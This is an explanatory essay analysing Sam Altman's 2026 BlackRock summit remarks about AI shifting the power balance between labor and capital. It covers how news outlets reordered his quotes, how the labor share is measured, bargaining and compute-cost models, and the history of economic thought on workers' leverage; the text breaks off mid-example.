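# Sam Altman's 2026 BlackRock summit remarks on AI, labor and capital

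## What Altman said at the BlackRock summit

On 11 March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that AI is changing how capitalism works. He said capitalism has depended on a rough balance of power between labor and capital, and that this balance changes if people in many current jobs struggle to outwork a machine. He also said he did not think anyone knows what to do. These remarks took about a minute and a half at the end of a long interview that was mostly about data centers, electricity and competition between countries.

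Altman ran Y Combinator, an accelerator for young companies, from 2014 to 2019. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), was to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT.

### The summit and the interviewer

BlackRock, an asset manager that invests about $14 trillion, held the conference with Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), its arm for investing in energy, transport and digital infrastructure. The theme, according to BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026), was "Building America's Future Together: The Infrastructure Opportunity", and the firm estimated that the country needs roughly $10 trillion in investment. Attendance was by invitation. In a February 2026 press release, BlackRock listed speakers including three cabinet secretaries,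 senators from both parties, the heads of Chevron and UPS, and the presidents of the building trades federation and the Teamsters union.

The summit was an odd place to say that workers are losing their leverage, because its hosts were complaining of a shortage of workers. *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure ‘bottlenecks’* (Witkowski, 2026) reported beforehand that BlackRock saw the data center boom's need for money and workers as one of the country's "most stubborn bottlenecks". Altman agreed. He said that whether the current shortage was of turbines, transformers or memory chips, the people he asked about speeding things up told him they needed more skilled tradespeople. OpenAI had announced a training partnership with the building trades unions that morning. So his closing remark about labor and capital cannot have meant all labor, at least not yet, and his wording ("many of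 our current jobs") allows for exceptions.

The fullest record of the conversation is Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, which labels the speakers only "Interviewer" and "Interviewee". The interviewer is Adebayo (Bayo) Ogunlesi, the chairman and chief executive of GIP. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* and Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) both name him. He says "we at BlackRock", but he also asks about the AI tools "that we are developing at OpenAI" and remarks that "we're building our own chip". This fits his positions at the two companies. When OpenAI (2025) announced in January 2025 that he was joining its board, he was already a senior managing director of BlackRock and sat on BlackRock's board.

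An OpenAI director interviewed Altman, the company's chief executive, at an event the director was co-hosting. The interview was friendly, and nobody on stage pressed Altman on the admission that later made headlines.

### The terms he used

Economists use *labor* to mean both the people who live by selling their work and the work itself. *Capital* means productive assets, such as machines, buildings, software and data centers, and by extension their owners. Altman used both meanings of capital in one sentence. The "capital" that balances labor has to be the owners, because only people can have power over one another. The GPU he mentioned a few words later is capital in the literal sense of a productive asset.

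A *GPU*, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip on which companies train and run most AI models. Altman explained training and inference on stage after Ogunlesi suggested that not everyone in the audience would know the terms. In training, a vast number of GPUs "crunch for weeks or months" on data and produce a file of numbers, the model. In inference, the model responds to a question, which takes far less computing. To "outwork a GPU" therefore means to do a job better or more cheaply than an AI model running on one.

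Altman said that OpenAI is always short of *compute*, the computing capacity for training and running models. The company had just raised $110 billion, with Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the investment group SoftBank as partners. When Ogunlesi asked what the money was for, Altman said infrastructure, which OpenAI has to pay for long before the revenue arrives.

OpenAI sells *tokens*, the small units of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and produces. Altman expects every model maker's business to be essentially selling tokens. They cost more when they come from a larger model or from one that reasons for longer, and he thought customers would someday spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem. He said he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and a few minutes later described people buying it "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. The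 two phrases conflict, but his argument was about supply. If compute runs short, he argued, either the price rises and rich people get the AI, or society has to ration it. He preferred to "flood the market". He calls the result *abundance*, meaning that intelligence and the goods it helps make are very cheap and plentiful.

The worry about labor is that employers could buy tokens instead of hours of a person's work, and the money would go to whoever owns the model and the chips.

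### The closing exchange, in order

Rev's transcript begins partway through an answer. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which Fortune published the day after the summit, describes the opening. Altman claimed that over the previous few months AI had crossed a threshold into "major economic utility". He said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, would very soon take on work lasting days or weeks, and that a new generation of startups preferred spending on computing power to hiring. He also thought that by late 2028 there might be more cognitive capacity inside data centers than outside them, an idea he returned to at the end.

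The closing exchange began when Ogunlesi asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race. Altman answered in part that American companies, scientists and government agencies might adopt AI too slowly, and he listed public dislike of AI among the "potential headwinds". He said that AI is "not very popular in the US right now", that people blame data centers for higher electricity prices, and that almost every company that lays off staff blames AI, "whether or not it really is about AI" (a practice known as AI washing). He mentioned layoffs here as something that could slow adoption and didn't discuss the workers themselves. Others at the summit did, including Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania, whom BlackRock quotes as saying that people are scared about what AI means for their jobs.

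Ogunlesi then suggested to Altman that AI could be the foundation of an immense gain in productivity. "Yes, for sure," Altman replied, but he said the way of measuring it would have to change. He could imagine quality of life going up and up while gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, "goes down and down" in a very long deflation. He said he did not know what it means to live in a world like that.

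Ogunlesi asked on this subject whether we are "thinking about these challenges and issues the right way" and starting to talk about them. In his famous answer, Altman said that we are starting to. He said that if an easy consensus answer existed, people would have acted on it by now, "so I don't think anyone knows what to do". He added that things society has depended on for a long time are all coming into question at once.

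Altman then gave examples. A few weeks earlier, he had read a line online that stuck with him, saying that humanity has spent centuries learning to structure society around scarcity and that almost none of this helps with managing abundance. He said this was a real change to how capitalism has worked. He then turned to workers, saying that capitalism has also relied on "somewhat of a power balance" between labor and capital. If people in many of today's jobs find it hard "to outwork a GPU", he said, "then that changes". He noticed that time was up and said he had a list of ten such things, all changing together.

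Altman closed more optimistically. "I'm not a long-term jobs doomer," he said, adding that people will figure out new things to do. He said he was not a long-term doomer about capitalism either, and believed in it very deeply. But he warned that "the next few years are going to be a painful adjustment", with some intense and uncomfortable debates. Ogunlesi proposed that they come back in five years, which would be March 2031, to see how everyone had navigated it, and Altman agreed.

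### How Fortune and Futurism rearranged it

Most people who know these remarks know them in a different order. In Fortune, Lichtenberg puts the GPU sentence first, writes that the matter "frankly, stumps" Altman, and then quotes him saying that nobody knows what to do. In *Sam Altman Admits That AI Is Disrupting the Basic Fabric of Capitalism*, on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins took the quotations from Fortune, dropped the words between them, and printed the two sentences as one continuous statement.

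| Remark | Start of the passage in Rev's transcript | Order in Lichtenberg | Order in Wilkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence "too cheap to meter" | 03:12 | 5 | 5 |
| Companies blame AI for layoffs | 26:29 | 1 | 1 |
| GDP may fall as life improves | 27:46 | 6 | absent |
| "I don't think anyone knows what to do" | 28:52 | 4 | 4 |
| From scarcity to abundance | 29:11 | 2 | 2 |
| Labor, capital and the GPU | 29:11 | 3 | 3 |
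| "Not a long-term jobs doomer" | 29:56 | 7 | absent |
| A painful few years | 29:56 | 8 | absent |

Rev's transcript has the sentences in the right order, because "yes, we are starting to" makes sense only as a reply to Ogunlesi's question. The transcript does get some words wrong, such as "impute supply" where Blaze Media has "compute supply", but mishearing a word would not change the order of the sentences.

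Altman said he was at a loss about how to measure prosperity, what endless deflation would mean, and, more generally, how a society copes when many of its working assumptions fail together. The balance between labor and capital was the second of what he said were ten examples. News articles can reasonably lead with a speech's most striking line, but because of how Fortune and Futurism reordered his remarks, their readers will conclude that he was at a loss specifically about the shrinking power of workers.

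Labor and capital were plainly among the things Altman had in mind when he said that nobody knows what to do, since he named them within a minute of saying it. Even in their true order, his remarks don't show that he had a plan. After the GPU sentence he went to his list of ten and then to reassurance, without proposing anything for workers. He came nearest to an answer several minutes earlier, when he said that the rules for AI belong to "the will of the people working through the democratic process", which leaves open what those rules should be. Fortune's headline that Altman "says nobody knows what to do about it" is therefore too narrow, but not fabricated.

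Wilkins's version strays further from what Altman said. He writes that Altman granted that AI lets business owners "radically erode worker power". Altman's sentence began with "if" and ended with "that changes". The direction of the change is easy to guess, but "radically" is Wilkins's word. Wilkins also says that Altman reinforced the point "later in the BlackRock appearance" with the line about intelligence too cheap to meter. Altman had said that about 25 minutes before his remark about labor, in answer to a question about fundraising.

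Lichtenberg also makes a smaller slip about a date. He writes that Altman insisted "back in December" that he was not a long-term jobs doomer, but the phrase is in the transcript of the March interview, seconds before the end. Altman has most likely said it more than once. Hiner (2025), in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*, quotes him as saying "I am not a jobs doomer" in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which Kantrowitz (2025) published on 18 December 2025 as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. The December quotation doesn't include "long-term", which Altman added at the summit before warning about the next few years.

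### The claims to test

The exchange contains several claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

1. Capitalism has depended on a power balance between labor and capital. This is partly history and partly a matter of what "power" means when an employer and a worker strike a deal.
2. People in many current jobs will find it hard to outwork an AI model. Altman put this as a condition, and whether it holds depends on cost as well as on ability.
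3. If they do find it hard, the balance changes. This could be false even if the condition is met, for example if cheap machine work raises the demand for whatever people still do better.
4. Many companies blame AI for layoffs that it did not cause. The truer this is, the less the layoffs so far can show about the power of AI to replace anyone.
5. Life can get better for a long time while measured GDP falls.
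6. The next few years will hurt, and after that people will find new things to do. Altman gave no dates, though he did accept an appointment for 2031.
7. Nobody knows what to do. Altman inferred this from the lack of an "easy consensus answer", and the inference is weak. People may disagree about a remedy because it is costly, or because it takes something from those who would have to agree to it, and it may work all the same.

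## What a balance between labor and capital means

Altman's first claim was that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance" between labor and capital. The headline on Lichtenberg's article shortened this to "the labor-capital balance". Without the word "power", readers could easily take the claim to be about how much money each side gets. "Balance" could mean that or at least three other things, and the four can change in different directions.

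The *labor share* is the fraction of an economy's income paid to workers as wages and benefits. The *level of wages* is what workers earn, usually adjusted for prices. *Bargaining power* is how much of the gain from working together one side can claim, given what each side could do without the other. The *distribution of wealth* describes who owns the capital, and so who receives the income that does not go to labor.

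The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. If each worker produces $100,000 and labor gets 60 percent, the average wage is $60,000. If output per worker then rises to $130,000, the average wage rises to $65,000 even though labor's share falls to 50 percent. Economist Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* expresses the same relation in growth rates, with the change in the labor share equal to pay growth minus inflation minus productivity growth. If pay rises 4 percent, prices 3 percent and productivity 2 percent, workers can buy about 1 percent more, but labor's share shrinks by about 1 percent.

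Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further, arguing that more automation would raise average wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries while lowering the labor share. They attribute about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. These estimates are shaky because they come from a formula that contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would reverse the US result. The argument also assumes a competitive economy, where nobody has market power, so it can't settle a claim about power. Where the labor share falls because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

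Ownership matters because a falling labor share does less harm to people who also own some of the capital. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, where a public fund invests the profits from oil. In the United States, AI has pushed up share prices, but Bernstein notes that the wealthy hold most shares and the bottom half hold none.

### Measuring the labor share

The usual US figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Giandrea and Sprague (2017), in *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, explain the agency's method, which comes down to this:

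labor share = (employees' pay + estimated pay of the self-employed) ÷ output

Pay includes bonuses, tips, severance payments and benefits such as employers' pension contributions. Output is gross value added, or what businesses produce minus what they buy from other businesses to produce it. The series leaves out farms, government and nonprofits, and covers about three quarters of the economy. It counts both a chief executive's pay and a low-wage worker's pay as labor income, so labor's share can hold steady while most workers fall behind.

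The income of the self-employed is hard to divide between labor and capital because it includes both. A plumber who owns a van earns partly from the work and partly from the van, and nobody records the split. The BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay for their work as employees do, and treats the rest of their income as a return on capital. In 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this method gave the absurd result that their estimated pay exceeded their total income, which would mean that the return on their capital was negative.

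*Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, an OECD paper, uses a finer method, assigning each self-employed person the average earnings of employees of the same sex, age group, industry and education. This raises the estimated US labor share by 2.5 percentage points. The problem is much larger in comparisons across countries. *Getting Income Shares Right* criticizes a common calculation that puts labor's share at about 5 percent of national income in some countries and about 80 percent in others. According to the paper, most of that spread arises because the calculation misses much of what the self-employed earn by working.

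Tax law can also affect whether income counts as wages or profit. Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on American business owners who changed their companies' legal form so that earnings passed directly to their personal tax returns. Income that would have counted as wages then counted as profit. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 2000 to such changes, mostly in fields like finance and health care, where owners often work in their own businesses.

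Depreciation is the value that buildings, equipment and software lose each year as they wear out or go out of date. A company has to spend that much to replace what it loses, so the money is part of gross output, but neither workers nor owners can take it home. Giandrea and Sprague recommend the gross measure for comparing pay with productivity, and the net measure, which subtracts depreciation, for calculating workers' share of what is available to consume. Depreciation is likely to matter more as companies invest in GPUs, which go out of date much faster than buildings.

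DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, work through the US accounts for the second quarter of 2026. Depreciation took nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income, about as much as after-tax profits, interest and rents together. Their figures give four different labor shares for the same three months:

| Counted as labor income | Divided by | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
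| Employees' pay | All gross domestic income | 50.4% |
| Employees' pay plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Output of nonfarm business (the BLS measure) | 53% |
| Employees' pay | Income after depreciation, corporate tax, and taxes on production and imports | 68.3% |
| Employees' pay plus all income of the self-employed | The same net income | 77.4% |

DiSalvo and York work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank, and prefer the net figures. They rightly object to calling the other half of gross income "capital's share", since depreciation and sales taxes are not income to any owner. But their net measure excludes corporate tax from profits while including income tax in wages. Adding corporate tax back to profits would lower labor's share from 68.3 percent to about 66.

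These choices affect both the level and the trend of labor's share, though they do not eliminate the fall everywhere. In *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that gross and net labor shares had generally declined together in most countries over the previous four decades.

### A worked example of bargaining power

Altman used the word "power", which in a wage negotiation can be described in terms of each side's fallback and a shared surplus. A side's fallback is what it would get if the two failed to agree. The surplus is what they can produce together beyond the two fallbacks, and they bargain over how to divide it.

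Suppose a worker produces $100,000 a year and could earn $50,000 elsewhere. Without the worker, the employer would make $10,000, perhaps by spreading a little of the work among other staff. The surplus is $100,000 − $50,000 − $10,000, or $40,000. If the worker and employer split it equally, the worker gets the $50,000 fallback plus $20,000, for a wage of $70,000. The employer keeps the remaining $30,000.

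Now suppose that an AI system can do a poor version of the job, and would leave the employer with $40,000 a year after paying for it. The worker is still far better at the job and produces $100,000, but the surplus has shrunk to $10,000, and an equal split gives a wage of $55,000. The employer has laid nobody off and may never use the system. The worker has lost $15,000 a year because the employer can now do without them more easily.

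In general, with *Y* for output, *W* for the worker's fallback, *E* for the employer's fallback and *b* for the fraction of the surplus that the worker gets:

wage = *W* + *b*(*Y* − *W* − *E*)

With an equal split, *b* is one half, so every extra dollar in the employer's fallback takes 50 cents off the wage. AI could change the other numbers too:

| Case | Output | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Surplus | Wage |
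|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| AI can do the job poorly | $100,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| AI also lowers pay in the worker's other options | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| AI does the job poorly alone but makes the worker more productive | $150,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |

In the last case the wage rises by $10,000, but the worker's share of the output falls from 70 percent to 53 percent. Measured by wages, AI has helped this worker, but it has also lowered the labor share and so shifted the balance toward capital.

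In the original example, the employer gains by replacing the worker only when its fallback is worth more than $50,000, because beyond that point the two have nothing to gain from each other. By then the wage has already fallen to $50,000. Altman said that the balance changes if people find it hard "to outwork a GPU", but this condition is stricter than it needs to be, because the worker in the example takes a pay cut while still outworking the GPU by a wide margin.

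Tougher bargaining would not restore the old wage either. Once the surplus is $10,000, even a worker who got all of it would earn $60,000, less than the original $70,000.

The example assumes an equal split and ignores the fact that employers can't renegotiate pay every time a new model comes out. More importantly, it describes workers who would lose something by leaving. In a fully competitive labor market, another employer would offer this worker nearly all the value they add, leaving almost no surplus to divide. A better fallback for one employer would then hardly affect the wage, although AI could still lower it by reducing what all the other employers would pay. The example therefore applies less to workers who can easily find another job as good.

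### Whether the two sides were ever balanced

Wilkins paraphrased Altman's "somewhat of a power balance" as a "delicate equilibrium", which is a stronger claim. He then said that how balanced labor and capital have been is "certainly up for debate", but did not pursue the question. The debate goes back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*.

Smith thought it was easy to see that employers would normally win a dispute over pay. They were few and could combine quietly, and Parliament had passed many laws against workers combining to raise wages but none against employers combining to lower them. Employers could also wait longer, since most could live for a year or two on their savings, while many workers could not last a week without a job. In terms of the wage example, those workers' fallback was close to zero. Smith granted that in the long run employers may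 need workers as much as workers need them, "but the necessity is not so immediate".

Smith did see one situation in which workers gained without organizing. When an economy grows fast enough that employers run short of workers, they bid against each other, and this "scarcity of hands" breaks up their combination to hold down wages. Smith used this to explain why common laborers earned more in New York than in London, although England was the richer country. He thought workers' strength depended on growth and that employers normally had the advantage. The shortage of electricians and other tradespeople that Altman described at the summit is the same kind of situation.

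Karl Marx thought that growth would not help workers for long. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he argued that capital "works on both sides at the same time", creating jobs while also putting people out of work, because much investment goes into machines that do what workers did. The unemployed form an "industrial reserve army", and wages rise when it shrinks and fall when it grows. His example was English farm districts between 1849 and 1859, where railways, factories, mines and war drew workers away. Weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. Farmers then brought in more machinery, and soon there were too many laborers again.

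Marx's unemployed, like the AI system in the wage example, hold down the pay of people who still have work by giving the employer an alternative to them. This mechanism is convincing and close to what Altman seems to fear. But the forecast that workers would stay at the mercy of this reserve army of the unemployed was much less accurate. The economist Nicholas Kaldor included real wage growth in a 1957 list of long-run regularities that the Federal Reserve reproduces.

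*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) extends Marx's theory to an economy in which AI replaces nearly all workers and no new kinds of work make up for the lost jobs. In this model, profits fall to zero along with wages, so capital loses too. But this result follows almost directly from Song's assumption that only human labor creates new value. A company that rents out GPUs for more than they cost makes a profit whichever theory of value is correct.

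The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith makes the best case for a real balance. *The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints the chapter of his 1952 book *American Capitalism* that sets out "countervailing power", the idea that economic power on one side of a market provokes people on the other side to organize against it. His clearest example was steel, where workers as late as the early 1920s had a twelve-hour day and a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. In his view, the steel companies' power brought the steelworkers' union into being. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014) describes the outcome as "a rough equilibrium", which is very close to Altman's phrase.

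Galbraith noted that unions were strong in the car, steel, rubber and electrical industries, where a few large corporations dominated and had profits worth sharing. They were weak in shoemaking and textiles, and almost absent from farming except in California, where farms were large. He explained exceptions, such as the coal mining and clothing unions, separately. He also admitted that bargaining strength depends on the economy, since even unorganized workers do well when demand is strong, and the strongest union loses ground when demand is weak.

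A union changes what an employer can do if workers refuse its terms. If one steelworker quits, the mill can hire another, but if all of them strike, it stops. A machine that could run the mill without them would therefore take away the bargaining power the union had gained. Galbraith expected countervailing power to keep reappearing wherever private power grew, but later events have counted against this. Autor and Kausik list the declining bargaining power of unions among the leading explanations for the fall in the labor share. Capitalism also existed long before the balance Galbraith described, including in periods when it was illegal for workers to organize, so it can hardly have depended on strong unions.

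Balance can also mean a stable division of income, as in Kaldor's list. He observed that labor and capital each received a roughly constant share of national income over long periods. Keynes had already called this stability one of the "best-established" facts in economic statistics. *Factor Shares in the Long Term* asks why the shares held so steady while the relative amounts of labor and capital changed drastically. Smith (2019) describes an early check in which economists looked for trends in several such ratios in US data for 1900 to 1953. They found trends in most of the ratios but none in the wage share.

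Workers' share of income showed no trend over those years, which run from before the twelve-hour day ended in steel to the height of Galbraith's unions. If workers' power rose that much, their share of income is a poor gauge of it, and the lack of a trend doesn't prove that labor and capital were evenly matched.

Economic models can also produce a constant labor share without any bargaining. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard growth model as *Y* = *AK*<sup>α</sup>*L*<sup>1−α</sup>, in which output *Y* depends on technology *A*, capital *K* and labor *L*. In that model labor's share is always 1 − α, however good the technology gets, because the formula fixes the elasticity of substitution (how easily capital can replace labor) at 1. The model could not account for the decline in labor's share that began in many rich countries in the 1980s, and economists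 turned to more flexible formulas.

Altman's premise is true if "balance" means mutual need. For as long as capitalism has existed, owners have needed large numbers of people to get much out of their capital. Even Adam Smith, who thought employers nearly always had the advantage, accepted that they needed workers. This need didn't make the two sides equal, but it let workers put pressure on employers by leaving when labor was scarce or by striking once they had organized. Altman's qualifier "somewhat" is consistent with a balance this unequal.

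This is also the reading under which a GPU would matter most, because owners can manage without the workers if a machine does the work.

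## The argument that workers cannot outwork a GPU

Altman's sentence about the GPU leaves most of its reasoning unstated. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI can do the tasks that make up many current jobs.
2. It does them for less than the worker's wage.
3. Employers can buy as much of it as they want.
4. Workers who lose their tasks to AI find no others that pay as well.

If all of these are true, labor loses income. Labor can lose bargaining power under weaker conditions, because an employer with even a poor substitute for a worker can offer less. News about AI and jobs is mostly about what the models can do, but economists disagree more about how much computing power there will be and what else people could do for a living.

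### Whether AI can do the work

Tests built from real work give the best reason to doubt that AI can yet do many whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI and graded the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so an employer could not safely leave the checking to them.

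Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain why ordinary benchmarks give a more favorable picture. Designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without a human standard for comparison. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Research on people who use AI at work has a similar limitation. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that over 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so the productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials may not carry over to messier work.

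However, the scores are rising quickly. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to hand over parts of his job, AI failed every task. By October 2026, the two leading models averaged 65 percent on a wider set of Epoch's tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

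An employer also doesn't need a machine that can do a whole job. If AI handles the routine half of a department's work, the employer can give the other half to fewer people. For now, the premise holds for many computer tasks but not for most whole jobs. None of these tests covers physical work, where Altman described a shortage of workers.

### What the machine costs

Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). An employer who pays a worker $50 an hour could buy 1.25 million output tokens for the same amount, far more text than anyone writes in an hour.

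Prices per task are more informative. Agents' Last Exam is a test that more than 300 experts helped build from real projects in 55 non-physical occupations. Dawn Song, who announced the test, put the cost of a task at about $15.70 with Fable 5, $3.80 with GPT-5.5 and $1.33 with Composer 2.5, in figures reproduced in *AI #172*. The three performed at about the same level, so employers could pay nearly twelve times as much for similar results.

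But the price of an AI attempt leaves out the cost of checking the result and having a person redo the failures. Suppose a worker charges $200 for a task and an AI attempt costs $16. If checking costs $25, trying AI first saves money as long as it succeeds more than about 20 percent of the time. If checking costs $150, because the checker has to repeat most of the work, AI has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time. Cheap AI is therefore a greater threat to workers whose output is quick to check.

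*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. This doesn't necessarily help workers, because a cheaper model may be good enough. Altman's argument therefore looks strong on cost wherever AI can do the task reliably.

### Scarce compute and the ceiling on wages

Suppose AI can do a worker's task well. The employer still needs a GPU to run it, and that GPU could do other work. If a GPU-hour earns $50 in its best use, and the worker's task takes one GPU-hour, then using the GPU for that task costs $50 in lost earnings. Hiring a person to do it for $45 is cheaper, even if the person takes all day.

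This is *comparative advantage*, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A country can gain by buying goods that it could make more efficiently than the seller, if making them would take resources from something more valuable. Similarly, a person can be worse than a GPU at everything and still have work, as long as GPU time is scarce.

The worker can't earn more than $50, though, because the employer would use the GPU above that price. This maximum falls if so many data centers are built that another GPU-hour earns only $5, or if better software does the task with less computing.

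| GPU-hours the task needs | What a GPU-hour earns elsewhere | Most the worker can earn for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 1 | $5 | $5 |
| 0.1 | $50 | $5 |
| 0.1 | $5 | $0.50 |

So scarce compute protects wages. Flooding the market with intelligence, as Altman wants to do, would make AI cheaper for everyone, but it would also lower the ceiling on the pay of anyone whose work AI can do. Altman didn't connect cheaper AI to lower pay when he discussed labor and capital.

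Market power could keep compute scarce for longer. Jackson and Kanik (2026) find in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* that a monopoly seller of AI would charge more, sell less and displace fewer workers than competing sellers would. Workers whom AI can replace would lose less, but the economy would produce less.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines what happens to work after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computers being able to do all valuable work if they have enough compute. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He assumes that compute grows without limit. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or advancing science. He calls other work *supplementary*, and his examples include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic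 economics.

Ricardo's principle might suggest that people could keep some of the bottleneck work for themselves. But the number of people is limited, so whatever work they kept would fall behind everything else and hold up growth. It would then pay to move compute into that work too. In the long run, the wage of a person who competes with AI settles at

wage = *A* × *CEU*

where *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output, and *CEU* (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task the person does. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this, because otherwise automating it would pay.

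Output keeps growing with compute while wages stay under this ceiling, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, that the world's computers can perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, and that computing could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would be negligible next to 10<sup>54</sup>. But by the same estimates, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. If those figures are anywhere near right, Altman's guess that data centers might hold more cognitive capacity than people by late 2028 can be right only if models need far less computing than a brain for the same work.

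Fortune (2026) calls Restrepo's ceiling "in the long run, a low one". It is low compared with the size of the economy, but average wages in his model end up higher than they were before AGI. To prove this, he imagines a small group of workers who withdraw into a zone without AI and produce as people used to. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so their withdrawal can't raise the total. The workers must therefore have been adding and earning at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it.

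This proof offers limited reassurance. It holds only if the workers in the zone need no scarce resource except each other's labor. Restrepo acknowledges that if they also need land or energy, they have to compete with AI companies for it. The proof also compares wages with those in an economy with no compute, so it allows wages to rise far above that level and later fall most of the way back.

He describes how that could happen. If a lack of compute limits automation, wages adjust gradually and total wages keep rising. If a lack of suitable software limits it, employers automate a task as soon as the software works. When they automate the last task that only a certain group of workers could do, that group's pay drops at once, because it had included a premium for being irreplaceable. The second path looks more like the "painful adjustment" Altman predicted.

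Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on, either. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ him if models did everything he does better, faster and "for less than it costs me to eat". The objection is fair, because a worker in the bottom row of the table can find work at 50 cents a task and may still go hungry.

### Where displaced workers could go

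Economists who study automation usually describe a job as a bundle of tasks. In these *task models*, automation has a *displacement effect*, because machines take over tasks that people did. It also has a *productivity effect*, because lower costs and higher output raise demand for the tasks people still do. New tasks may also appear. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that employment can grow in an automated industry if customers respond to lower prices by buying much more.

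They also know of no academic work that systematically predicts new occupations. Altman's expectation that people "will figure out new things to do" therefore rests on precedent. The lack of such predictions isn't strong evidence against him, since nobody in 1900 could have listed most of today's jobs.

Workers do worst when technology displaces them from many tasks while hardly improving productivity. Autor and Kausik borrow the term "so-so" automation for this kind of technology. It produces little extra output to create demand for the workers elsewhere. An AI system that is only slightly cheaper than a call center could therefore be worse for labor than one that cures diseases.

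Jackson and Kanik's model shows how differently workers could fare. They divide workers into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Wages as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Workers AI can replace | Customer service, routine coding, legal clerking | Fall |
| Workers who use AI but neither build it nor compete with it | Doctors, teachers, many managers | Rise in line with GDP |
| Workers who are needed to build AI | Machine learning engineers, researchers | Rise faster than GDP |

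Nobody in this model becomes unemployed. Replaceable workers move to tasks where they don't compete with AI, including some of the work of building it, but the price of AI still sets their pay. Retraining wouldn't close the wage gap between them and the engineers, because while employers are still moving from people to AI, the ratio of the two wages depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many workers of each kind there are. A coder who becomes an engineer earns more, but this doesn't raise the pay of the remaining coders.

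The model is of little use for comparing labor with capital, because it contains no machines or buildings. In the model, AI is made entirely by labor, so when AI companies compete, workers as a whole receive all the income by construction. The model does show that "labor" in Altman's sentence may be too broad a category, since AI could affect a teacher and a legal clerk in opposite ways.

### More capital, or fewer tasks for people

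How AI divides income between labor and capital depends on the elasticity of substitution, the number saying how easily capital can replace labor. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

*Y* = [*aK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *a* is the weight on capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Suppose the weights are equal, labor stays at 1 and capital grows from 1 to 4. Output starts at 1, and labor gets 0.50 of it.

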